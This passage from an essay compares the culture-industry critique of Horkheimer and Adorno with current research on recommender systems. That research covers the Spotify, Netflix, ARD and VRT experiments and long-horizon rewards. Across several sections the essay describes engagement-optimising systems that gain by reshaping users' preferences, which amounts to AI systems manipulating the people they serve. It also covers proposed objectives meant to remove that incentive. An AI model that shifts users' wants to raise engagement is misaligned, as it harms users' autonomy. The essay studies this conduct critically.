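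Suppose Bob rates conspiracy content at −100 before a recommender system influences him and +100 afterwards, and the system shows it to him ten times. The original Bob would score the whole sequence at −1,000, the influenced Bob would score it at +1,000, and adding up what he feels at each step gives +800. The two Bobs agree on the facts, but the original Bob wants the system never to show him such content, even if he comes to like it, while the influenced Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he stops liking it.

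Most people will side with the original Bob, but that judgment doesn't follow from the numbers. The same figures could describe a teenager who hates the idea of piano practice and later can't imagine life without it. Carroll and colleagues observe that changing the story in this way, without changing the mathematics, can make the influence look desirable. It may therefore be impossible to work out the correct choice from the formal description.

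"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives that a designer might use. One of them, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the acceptable policies, it picks one that cannot be improved under one of those reward functions without making it worse under another.

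| Objective | Whose preferences judge the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Gives a reason to make people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Ignores everything the person objected to earlier |
| Myopic | The person's now, with no later steps | Still favours influence that pays at once |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can trap people in their first preferences |
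| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them, and can still reward influence |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Designers must decide which set that is |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | Often permits only inaction |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

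The first three rely on the judgement of the person the system is changing. Final reward is the most permissive, since a system only has to influence Bob once for him to approve. A myopic system will still choose clickbait, which gets a high rating now but leaves the user disillusioned afterwards. A longer horizon helps in that case because the total then includes the later disappointment.

A system can still influence people when it is judged by their initial, natural or privileged preferences, even though these standards seem safer because the system can't change them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, a system that uses his initial preferences will keep him one, and if he happens to recover, it will draw him back in. Such a system can also push people away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of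 a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet. He then hates being one, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

The constrained objective and ParetoUD guard against this by limiting what the system may do, but they tend to forbid too much. ParetoUD rightly rules out any policy that shows Bob conspiracy videos, because the original Bob objects. It would also rule out the piano lessons, because the teenager disliked them at first. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if doing nothing is the only acceptable policy, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

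A robot can do nothing by standing still, but a video app with no feed still has to show something, if only a search box, so even inaction has to be defined. The random recommender of 2022 was one attempt at a definition. Carroll and colleagues concede that it is often hard to say what inaction would be in practice, and they recommend extra caution in those cases.

### Two wants at once

A person's preferences can conflict with each other at a single moment, as well as with those of a past or imagined self. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models users as having a considered "system 2" that decides whether to start on an item and an impulsive "system 1" that decides how long to stay. In one of his examples, a woman wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She listens for longer if the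 service plays the singer, and the service is designed to maximise listening time.

She can steer the service by refusing the singer often enough. Suppose she listens for 30 minutes when she accepts the singer and 10 when she accepts calm music. She must then accept the singer less than a third of the time, because otherwise recommending the singer still brings the service at least as many minutes of listening as recommending calm music. Each time she refuses, she gives up a little pleasure now in exchange for better recommendations later. Steering is harder if many other users want the singer, since the service starts from data about everyone.

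Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon, which is how far ahead they must look to align the service with their own aims rather than end up serving the service's objectives. This horizon can be long, but a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that brings no other benefit, can shorten it considerably. Designers could therefore make it much easier for people to say that they don't want what they keep listening to.

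The baseline is the woman's own considered aim. She can report it today, so it is much easier to use than Marcuse's free individual or Carroll and colleagues' natural preferences. It also fits the consumers at the end of the 1944 chapter, who see through products and buy them anyway. But the model assumes that a user's interests stay fixed throughout a session, so it doesn't cover a service that gradually changes the considered aim itself. It also stipulates that the considered aim is the true one, and Friedman's case of the obedient wife shows why that isn't always safe.

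### How far the difficulty is the same

The philosophers' baselines have fairly close counterparts among the technical ones. Closing the cinemas corresponds to an inaction policy for a whole industry, Marcuse's free individual corresponds to a privileged judge, and the utilitarian comparison that Mongin describes is close to real-time reward. Even with better measurement, a critic in either tradition would have to choose a version of the person and justify giving that version authority over the one who now says she is happy.

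The causal question is different for recommender systems because a platform can assign feeds at random, while Horkheimer and Adorno could not observe a contemporary America without radio. Their baseline is also more remote. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 model includes only states of mind that some policy could bring about, and they note that including the selves people merely aspire to would require further judgements. Marcuse's free individual may well be one of these aspirational selves. Marcuse would also reject ParetoUD because it gives the manipulated Bob a veto, and he does not accept a manipulated person's answer as that person's own.

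The formal work shows that the old problem remains even when a person's possible preferences are completely known. Complaints about the ignorance of the masses or the arrogance of their critics could not have established this. The work also shows that a system can have an incentive to change people's preferences even if it serves only the ones they started with. And it measures, at least in simulation, what is lost by choosing a particular baseline.

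Somebody still has to choose the baseline, the weights and the rule that turns clicks into preferences. Carroll and colleagues gave their three standards equal weight in 2022, and a company that did the same would be a modest version of the tribunal that Marcuse rejected. Elster considers the objection that any attempt to correct people's preferences amounts to censorship and would be misused by those in power. He prefers public debate, in which people can't simply argue that a policy is good for them and may gradually come to care about what is good for others. But he admits that people sometimes change their minds in a debate just to make their beliefs match what they have been saying, and he doesn't count preferences formed that way as autonomous either.

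## Uniform products and personalised feeds

A critic who has chosen a baseline must also say how people now differ from it. Horkheimer and Adorno argued mainly that people had become more alike. Near the start of their chapter they complain that culture makes everything similar, and their standard example is a radio network that sends the same programmes to every home. A recommender sends hardly any two people the same thing. If uniform supply harmed listeners in 1944, personalisation seems more likely to reduce that harm than to continue it.

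The objection that feeds are personalised is a good one because it applies to Adorno's account of how preferences form as well as to his claim that products are uniform. Adorno thought that people came to like a hit partly because they knew everyone else was hearing it too. A listener whose feed is full of Bulgarian choirs gets no such encouragement. A radio station also has to play the same song to all its listeners, whereas a streaming service can play a different song to each user at the same time.

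### Sorting by taste

Critical theorists who write about streaming reply that the thesis covered the sorting of customers into types as well as the sameness of products. Expósito Reyes (2023), in *Dialéctica de la Ilustración en tiempo de la razón algorítmica*, applies the 1944 line about providing something for everyone to Spotify's "taste profiles". The Echo Nest, a data company that Spotify bought in 2014, developed these profiles from what each listener plays, skips and saves. They measure the listener's affinity for each artist, how varied and how mainstream the listener's choices are, how much older music they include, and how willing the listener is to try something unfamiliar. Spotify also tracks more than 6,000 genres. On this view, Spotify sorts its customers as the old research charts did, but into more types.

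Other listeners' choices also shape lists that look personal. Spotify makes Discover Weekly, a list of 30 songs that each user gets on Mondays, by searching other playlists for songs that go with what the user already likes. According to Expósito Reyes, it gives more weight to playlists that have many followers or that Spotify made itself. The company also groups listeners by occasion. It treats someone about to go for a run as more like other runners than like the same person half an hour earlier, and it sells advertising aimed at such moments.

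Carrasco-Campos (2025) generalises the argument in *Capitalismo de plataformas y cultura administrada*. He considers the products thoroughly homogenised, with the remaining differences mainly in which products each user is shown. On this view, diversity becomes a managed catalogue of profitable niches. This extends the concept of pseudo-individualisation from superficial variations between songs to personalised lists.

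These writers are right that sorting was part of the thesis, but that answers only part of the objection. A good public library also has something for everyone. To show that a personalised feed is worse, a critic has to establish either that its niches differ only superficially or that sorting people changes them.

Carrasco-Campos asserts that the differences are superficial, but his article is theoretical and offers no data. He writes that the greater the appearance of freedom, the more deeply the system has structured desire in advance. By that principle, a service with one channel and a service with a million would both confirm the thesis. He does allow for resistance, such as "glitch art", in which artists corrupt digital files to expose how the technology works.

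Expósito Reyes argues that listeners may gradually come to resemble their profiles, because the system addresses every recommendation to the profile. This would be a preference shift, and researchers could look for it, but he gives no evidence that it happens. His complaint that the public demands Taylor Swift and Bad Bunny over Bob Dylan is a judgement of the music's worth, which doesn't depend on whether profiles change anyone.

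### Resembling one's profile

In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Etienne Brown (2025) draws on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want, rather than on critical theory. He agrees that feeds often serve desires their users would disown, but he thinks a feed can also help people understand themselves. He cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters.

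Expósito Reyes holds that a person who grows to resemble a profile has lost some individuality, while for Brown the person may have discovered something true. House's story fits either description, since her view of herself changed after the recommendations appeared. Which description is right depends on whether the system detected an existing attraction or helped to produce one, and her viewing record alone could not settle that.

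Brown accepts that profiles can mislead. In one of his invented cases, a system shows Farah, a progressive Muslim, posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because she lives in a heavily Muslim part of London. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their choices and give users more control, though he recognises that too much control could prevent discoveries like House's. Carrasco-Campos warns critics against settling for such practical fixes. He wants culture to keep the power to reject the existing order, which a better-explained feed could leave unchanged.

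Brown also points out that a recommender's categories, unlike those of the 1940s, are by-products of prediction and may not match any group that anyone could name. The other two tend to pass over this difference. The buyer of an expensive magazine knew what kind of person it was for and could try to become one, but nobody can consciously imitate a type that exists only as a pattern in a neural network. If listeners come to resemble such a profile, the more likely cause is what the system offers them rather than a wish to fit in.

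### Ten podcasts to try

In the spring of 2019, Spotify ran an experiment that came close to comparing the old sorting by demographic group with the new sorting by individual behaviour. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, the app showed each user a row of ten podcasts. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country, a selection close to what a research chart of the 1940s could have supplied. For the other group, a neural network chose the podcasts, mainly from the music each person had played.

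The researchers measured the variety in each person's listening by entropy, $-\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$, where $s_c$ is the share of that listening in category $c$. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, one who splits their time equally between two categories scores 0.69, and one who splits it equally among four scores 1.39. The researchers measured variety across listeners by calculating how far each person's mix of categories was from the average mix.

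| | Change with personalised suggestions |
|---|---|
| Podcasts streamed per user | +28.90% |
| Variety within each listener | −11.51% |
| Variety across listeners | +5.96% |

Personalisation thus made listeners less alike, whereas the simple version of the thesis predicts that they would become more alike. Each listener also kept to a narrower range of subjects.

The figure for variety within listeners covers only people who played at least one podcast. Personalisation increased their number by 36 percent, so the fall may just reflect newcomers with narrower interests. In a revised version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast in either group and got a similar fall of 11.29 percent, although nobody can observe directly who those people were.

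The category labels are another weakness. The makers of the podcast "World's Best Parents" gave it four labels, so a person who played only that podcast, once, would score 1.39, as if they had explored four subjects. If the neural network favoured podcasts with fewer labels, some of the narrowing came from the labelling, though Holtz and colleagues accept that they can't tell how much.

They also found 3.31 percent less variety in the podcasts that people reached through other parts of the app, and they suggest that recommendations may affect preferences. However, the effects shrank quickly over the eleven weeks after the experiment, and some disappeared. This makes a change in preferences less likely, because a lasting new taste should have survived the end of the experiment. But the row of suggestions vanished as soon as a user played or followed any podcast, and Spotify did not update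 it during the two weeks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effects of years of recommendations that respond to each choice.

Other field experiments have differed in the direction of the effect. Holtz and colleagues cite one on a news website, where personalisation also narrowed what each reader read, and another, by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar, in which a recommender left individual variety the same or greater but reduced variety overall. They explain the second result with four customers who each buy a different product, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to buy A and B, each customer's purchases become more varied, but the shop sells two products instead of four. A company can therefore truthfully report that its recommender increased the variety of each customer's purchases even when all its customers now buy the same products.

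### If Netflix recommended the same titles to everyone

The control group on Spotify still got lists that varied by age, gender and country. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimated what would happen if Netflix gave everyone the same list. The researchers, most of whom work at Netflix, fitted a model to the choices that about two million American users made among some 7,000 titles over five weeks in early 2025. They then replaced the recommendations in the model with those of three simpler systems. One of these was matrix factorisation, an older personalised method that infers tastes from patterns in who watched what.

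| Replacement | Viewing | Concentration on a few titles |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

"Viewing" here is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squares of the titles' shares of viewing. If four titles each have a quarter of the viewing, concentration is 0.25. If one has 70 percent and the others have 10 percent each, it is 0.52.

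The popularity list is the closest of the three to Horkheimer and Adorno's broadcaster, and it would concentrate viewing far more than the present system does. This strongly supports the objection, at least if sameness means that everyone watches the same titles. But the older personalised method would concentrate viewing almost as much, so feeds can differ from person to person and still send most people to the same few hits. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across the whole catalogue, hardly changes under any of the three. None of the figures measures how varied any one person's viewing is.

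The model calculates each user's current preferences from what that person has watched so far, so it allows tastes to change. The comparison, however, changes only the recommendations. Zielnicki and colleagues describe no step in which users build up a different viewing history, and so different tastes, under the new system. Their estimates are best read as what people with today's tastes would watch just after Netflix changed its recommender.

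Those tastes are partly the product of earlier recommendations. Zielnicki and colleagues compare how often people watch a Netflix title recommended to them with how often an average user would watch it without a recommendation. They attribute 51.3 percent of the gap to the title's existing appeal to the people who receive the recommendation, 41.9 percent to those people's stronger than average response to the recommendation, and 6.8 percent to the effect a recommendation has on the average user. This division is sensible for a company deciding what to show next. Adorno would have asked how much of the 51.3 percent came from what Netflix had already shown those people, much as he asked how past broadcasts had affected the Radio Project's listeners.

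### Simulated years

Researchers have mostly studied long-run effects with simulations, and the results depend heavily on whether the simulated users' preferences can change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt gave their users fixed preferences. The users know only roughly how much they will like an item and tend to pick items near the top of the recommender's list. The recommender learns from these picks as if they reflected only preferences, although its earlier lists also influenced the picks.

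Chaney and colleagues measured how much similar users' choices overlapped. If two people consume ten items each and have five in common, they share five of 15 different items, or a third. With eight in common, they share eight of 12, or two-thirds. The feedback loop made users' choices more alike than an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences would have, and users gained nothing from the extra similarity. People can therefore start to behave alike without any change in what they want.

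Ray Jiang and colleagues, in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), instead model users whose interests change in response to the feed. Clicking on an item raises the user's interest in it, and ignoring it lowers that interest. In a simplified version of this rule, both steps are the same size. Interest in an item that the user clicks on six times in ten then rises by two steps overall, which makes the next click more likely, while interest in an item clicked on four times in ten falls by two, so mild likes and dislikes both become extreme. In the simulations, this happened especially fast when the recommender knew the user's interests perfectly. Showing some items at random and steadily adding new ones slowed it down.

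This model describes one person's interests narrowing, and two such people may well end up with opposite obsessions. Neither this model nor the simulated news site whose user base collapsed to a single type includes boredom, which might let the feedback loop correct itself. The podcast experiment tested neither simulation, because its suggestions did not adapt to listeners' responses.

### Identical products, narrower people, predictable people

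The claim that everyone gets identical products doesn't hold for personalised feeds, and the Spotify and Netflix figures are evidence against it. A defender could still argue that different titles share one formula, which counts of titles and categories can't test. Adorno and Horkheimer said that regular filmgoers could tell from the opening scenes how a film would end, so researchers could test the argument by showing people the first ten minutes of films from many niches and asking them to guess the endings. If fans of Korean thrillers could predict the endings of Christmas romances as accurately as those of Korean thrillers, the niches would have more in common than their labels suggest. Different feeds can also influence people in the same direction, as X's algorithm did when it made some users' opinions more conservative.

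The evidence supports a modest form of the claim that individuals become narrower. Some recommenders, while in use, narrow what some people consume, but others do not, and the best experiment found that the effect faded. So far, the evidence is about people's behaviour, not their taste.

The claim that people become more predictable fits the critical theorists' reply best, since a person who has grown into a profile should be easy to predict however unusual the profile is. Stuart Russell feared that click-maximising systems would have this effect. None of the evidence on variety establishes it, because people whose choices are equally varied can differ in how predictable they are. Someone who strictly alternates between football and gardening and someone who chooses between them by coin toss both have an entropy of 0.69, but an observer can predict the first person's next choice every time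 and the second person's only half the time.

An experiment could separate the three claims by randomly assigning people to a personalised feed or to a list of what is popular in their demographic group. After six months, everyone would choose from the same neutral menu for a few weeks. More overlap between people's choices would mean that they had become more alike, and lower entropy within each person's choices would mean that they had become narrower. To measure predictability, the researchers would train the same kind of model on an equal number of menu choices from each person and see how often it guessed the next one. The numbers must be equal because a platform gets better at predicting long-standing users as it collects more data about them. People with narrower choices are also usually easier to predict, so to support the predictability claim, prediction would have to improve by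 more than the fall in entropy could explain.

The same experiment could test whether listeners come to resemble their profiles. The researchers would save everyone's profile at the start, including the profiles of people whose feed would not use them. If Expósito Reyes is right, the menu choices of people on the personalised feed should end up closer to their saved profiles than the other group's choices are to theirs.

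## Whether owners, markets or learning algorithms are the cause

Even if an experiment showed that a feed had made people more predictable, critics could disagree about what to blame. Horkheimer and Adorno would blame the economic power behind the company that runs the feed, while Krueger and his co-authors would look first at how its engineers had trained it.

In the 1944 chapter, Adorno and Horkheimer reject the producers' claim that technology makes standardised products unavoidable. They attribute standardisation to technology's "function in today's economy". Radio, for example, can carry replies as well as broadcasts, but on their account, people who wanted to broadcast privately had to remain amateurs and accept organisation from above.

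Adorno and Horkheimer also think the culture companies are weak and have to appease the industries with real power, which are steel, petroleum, electricity and chemicals. They say the largest broadcaster depends on the electrical industry and the film studios depend on the banks. The American network NBC, for instance, belonged to RCA, which made radio sets. Adorno and Horkheimer add that executives are determined to reject anything that departs from their own rules or their ideas about consumers.

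This explains why a studio would avoid offending its bank, but not why its films would give people a taste for more of the same. Risk may be the missing step, because a bank wants its money back and a film that resembles last year's success looks safer than an experiment. But RCA could sell a radio to anyone who liked listening, whatever the programme, so it had less reason to care which tastes the public developed.

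### Selection without a planner

Adorno and Horkheimer are inconsistent about whether anyone intends the result. They accuse the companies of deliberately producing rubbish, but they also write that the power of society forces the mechanism on the industry, whose agencies give only "an artificial impression of being in command". They describe the industry's equipment and staff as part of an "economic mechanism of selection". On this version of the thesis, nobody has to plan the public's tastes. Producers who lose money on unusual films don't get another loan, so those who remain make familiar films.

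The outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues selected in a similar way and changed the learners' behaviour, even though the measure of success stayed the same. The two explanations are therefore compatible. A company's economic position can explain why it wants people to come back, and its learning method can explain whether its software learns to bring them back by changing them.

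Companies themselves also do a great deal of selection through experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts from three days to three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years, so they estimate the long-term effect from the short-term one. A company can therefore select for long-term use even if all its models are myopic.

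Some researchers would say that software can intend the result. Farquhar and colleagues treat an influence as intentional if a system has an incentive to exert it and does so. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) sets a similar condition, that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its goal. By this standard, the long-horizon video feed may intend to create a football fan even though no engineer does. But the definition does little to establish who is to blame. Once a company's own experiment has shown that a feed changes people, someone at the company decides whether to keep it.

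### How far ahead deployed systems look

A learning algorithm gains from changing a user only if its reward includes the extra engagement that follows the change. In the football example, a reward covering seven clips was enough because the user became a fan after five. If real tastes take months to change, a reward that stops at the end of a session will miss most of the gain.

At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues tested several rewards based on what users do after a recommendation. One adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots in the rest of the session and gives later actions less weight. When the team rewarded downloads and screenshots, the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action, such as a save or a search, rose by 0.36 percent and the number of weekly users by 0.1 percent. The tests on the home feed lasted three to four weeks. Pinterest now uses such rewards in its home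 feed, related images, search and notifications.

The people who tune these models optimise for longer-term results than the models do. Another reward penalises images that someone opens and closes almost at once without doing anything else. The first version used a one-second threshold for everyone and improved results on the home feed, but longer measurement showed that less active users were becoming less engaged and less likely to return. Wang and colleagues then set a half-second threshold for those users, and the problem disappeared. They also look for reward weights that improve retention without reducing immediate engagement.

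Wang and colleagues come closest to saying that they aim to change what people want when they describe a reward for new interests. The reward doubles the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with an item unlike their established interests. They believe that retention depends partly on "helping users build connections to new use cases". In the test, the share of weekly users with two or more such use cases rose by 0.18 percent. A person who saves a kitchen design for the first time may have already wanted a new kitchen, or the feed may have created that want, and the reward is the same in both cases. Either way, Pinterest expects to gain when users' interests widen, whereas Adorno expected the culture industry to gain from a less discriminating public.

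Other companies report similar time horizons. In *RecoMind*'s test on 40 million users of a video platform, a policy trained on the whole session produced 15.81 percent more watches of at least ten seconds than a one-step policy. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), also from Pinterest, extends the horizon to a week by rewarding images that people save and then return to. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by roughly 1 to 1.4 percent.

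The Chinese video company Kuaishou looks much further ahead. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, describe a system that considers the whole relationship between a viewer and the author of a video or live stream. It earns rewards when the viewer clicks, watches for long enough, follows the author and eventually sends a gift. The value of a recommendation is

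$$Q = r + \gamma Q',$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $Q'$ is the estimated value at the next interaction between the same two people. Because $Q'$ includes the interaction after that, later gifts count towards the decision to show the author now. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, a gift three interactions later would be worth about 0.73 of a gift today, whether those interactions took an hour or several months.

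The machine-learning argument depends on this kind of horizon. If viewers send more gifts as they grow fonder of an author, the system gains by making them fonder. Li and colleagues report higher user satisfaction and higher profits, but these could also come from introducing viewers to authors they would have liked anyway. The system's long-term estimates are also rough. Training requires two consecutive interactions, which the company's logs contained only 47 percent of the time, so a separate network predicts the next interaction.

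Optimizing a feed over a longer horizon can also make it better by critics' standards. Sigerson and colleagues describe how Facebook removed some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy or tabloid-like, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but higher than in a comparison group after three months.

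Such reversals seem to be rare. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, the results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same decision 95 percent of the time. However, two months may be too short for a change of taste to show.

### What would separate the explanations

If a public broadcaster took over a commercial feed and kept its learning method and rewards, the incentive to change people would remain, according to Krueger and colleagues. That seems right, but the comparison would be unfair to Adorno and Horkheimer, because owners influence a feed largely by choosing its rewards. A fairer comparison would let the broadcaster choose its own rewards and test whether its users' preferences changed less, or in a different direction.

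The reverse comparison keeps the owner and changes the algorithm. If the learning method matters most, replacing a long-horizon feed with a myopic one should reduce preference shift for as long as the new feed runs. Adorno and Horkheimer's account suggests that much of the shift would return, because the company would keep testing new versions and launching those that won back the lost engagement. Some of those versions might do so by changing people's preferences.

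ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster, has compared different algorithms under one owner. In *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 109,318 users of ARD's video service for two weeks to one of three personalised algorithms, a list chosen by editors, or random videos. The table gives the results in percent.

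| Source of recommendations | Recommendations clicked | Average share of a video watched | Share of catalogue recommended | Recommendations from the most popular 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95 | 36.8 | 100.0 | 44.5 |
| Editors | 1.20 | 32.7 | 3.6 | 98.0 |
| Neural network | 3.60 | 44.7 | 74.4 | 84.2 |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.60 | 45.3 | 70.4 | 80.8 |
| Similar items | 3.87 | 49.7 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

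Changing the recommendation method made a large difference even though the owner stayed the same. Each of the three personalised algorithms had triple the click rate of the editors' list, and they differed much less from one another. But the editors' list was short and nobody updated it during the test, which partly explains its poor results. None of the algorithms planned ahead, and Hauck and colleagues measured what people watched, so their results don't show whether planning further ahead would have changed anyone's taste.

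Publicly owned platforms can emphasise entertainment too. *Let Me Entertain You* (de Zoeten, Hauck and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2022 data from one of the largest German public video platforms. Entertainment made up 18 percent of the videos, but 47 percent of personalised recommendations and 69 percent of those chosen by editors. It attracted 54 percent of the clicks on personalised recommendations and 80 percent of the clicks on editors' recommendations.

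de Zoeten and colleagues conclude that people largely watch what the platform recommends. But the clicks could also follow the recommendations because both editors and algorithms have learned what people like. When people used the search box, 66 percent of their clicks were on entertainment, which suggests that many wanted it without a recommendation. They may, of course, have acquired that taste from earlier recommendations or from television.

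### A public duty to change tastes

The Flemish public broadcaster VRT has a government contract that requires it to develop a recommender that broadens people's tastes. Iordache, Martin and Johnson (2025), in *Public service algorithms*, compared VRT with the BBC, which has no such requirement. They interviewed 16 senior staff and specialists at the two broadcasters in 2024.

VRT gives each user a "taste score" based on six categories of programme. The score is 0 for someone who watches only one category and 100 for someone who divides their viewing equally among all six. Between September and December 2022, it doubled among users who started with a low score. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who spend September on a single drama series will often watch something else by December anyway. VRT's editors were also promoting a wider range of programmes, and the score measures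 viewing rather than taste.

If VRT's recommender works as intended, however, a public owner is deliberately shifting its audience's preferences. Ownership may therefore affect how a recommender shifts preferences more than whether it does. Hayek's poetry teacher has a similar aim, but VRT's critics could still ask who gave its editors the right to decide that a football fan should also watch opera.

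The BBC is under more pressure to compete than its ownership would suggest. Its chief product officer told Iordache and colleagues that personalisation should first "drive growth" and offer breadth once the BBC has shown people its value. A market researcher at VRT said the work would be much easier for a commercial company, which could simply give people more of the same. Both broadcasters compete for viewers with Netflix, and those viewers expect recommendations like Netflix's. This supports a modified economic explanation, in which competition for attention matters even when the owner does not seek a profit.

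Public broadcasters also find it hard to say what else a recommender should maximise. Piscopo, McGovern and colleagues (2024), who develop recommenders at the BBC, say in *Recommenders with values* that they have no clearly defined function for public-service values. They look for algorithms likely to increase engagement without compromising other aims, and editors then judge whether the recommendations are acceptable. Some measures do exist. Those used by the German broadcaster ZDF include how much of the catalogue its recommendations cover and how often they fall outside a viewer's known interests (Grün, 2023). But a broadcaster still has to decide how much viewing it would give up to score better on them.

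### Removing the reward for changing people

Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives try to remove the incentive without first deciding which preferences are good. They call preferences "delicate" because it is hard to say what they should be and easy to do harm by influencing them deliberately. If $Z_a$ stands for the preferences a person would develop after recommendation $a$, ordinary long-horizon training maximises the expected reward

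$$E[U(a, Z_a)].$$

A path-specific objective replaces $Z_a$ with $Z_{\bar a}$, the preferences the person would have developed after some default action $\bar a$:

$$E[U(a, Z_{\bar a})].$$

In the football example, ten football clips bring in 40 minutes of viewing and ten gardening clips bring in 30. If the default leaves the user's preferences as they are, the football clips count for only 20 minutes in training, so the feed shows gardening. If a World Cup makes the user a football fan anyway, the feed shows football.

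Designers still have to choose the default, so the problem of the baseline remains. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using the person's current preferences, a rule for how preferences normally develop, or a trusted policy such as random recommendations. They also show that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the quantity to be maximised, so engineers must simulate their users or make further assumptions about them.

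Even a perfect version of the method would remove only the incentive to change people, and a system can change them without that incentive. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a person who finds radicalising content the most interesting. The feed would show it because it interests them now, and they would still become more extreme. The method is safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that influence without such an incentive is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures, much as Hayek argued about consumers and rival producers. The seven-week experiment on X gives reason to doubt this, since switching on an ordinary engagement-driven feed shifted some opinions.

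The method also has to apply when a company chooses between systems, because launching whichever feed keeps the most users could undo the correction. In their simulated news feed, Farquhar and colleagues corrected the scores that the outer loop used to choose which recommenders to copy.

### Who would make the repair

Critics of the industry have good reason to think that a technical fix is not enough. If changing people is profitable, a company has little reason to stop, and the penalised training that Carroll and colleagues tested reduced engagement by about 30 percent in their simulation. The company would also decide which parts of a person count as delicate and what the default should be. Farquhar and colleagues themselves call the choice of what is delicate a complicated ethical decision. Adorno and Horkheimer would object to leaving this decision with those who already have the power.

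Engineers can reply that a new owner would need an objective too. A cooperative that trained a long-horizon feed to maximise viewing time would create the same incentive as a company with shareholders, and the BBC's experience shows that an owner can have good intentions and still lack a better objective. Replacing advertising with subscriptions may not remove the incentive either. A service that charges a monthly fee earns nothing from an extra hour of viewing, but it earns more when subscribers renew, so it may still gain by making them want what it offers.

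Giving users more control avoids some of these problems, because each person can choose a different objective. ISD, a research organisation that studies online harms, lists several controls that TikTok has introduced, including a feed without personalisation in 2023 and tools for managing topics in 2025. These could help someone who already wants to watch less football, but they are less useful to someone who has come to enjoy football because of the feed and so has no reason to reduce it. On X, people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept much the same opinions, so turning off an algorithmic feed may also fail to reverse changes it has already caused.

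VRT's contract combines the two kinds of remedy. The government set an aim that competition would not have produced, engineers turned it into a score, and a regulator checked the results. A regulator could use a similar arrangement to require path-specific objectives in both training and launch decisions. To check compliance, the regulator would need access to the company's experiments and its simulation of users, and would have to approve the default against which the company measured users' preferences.
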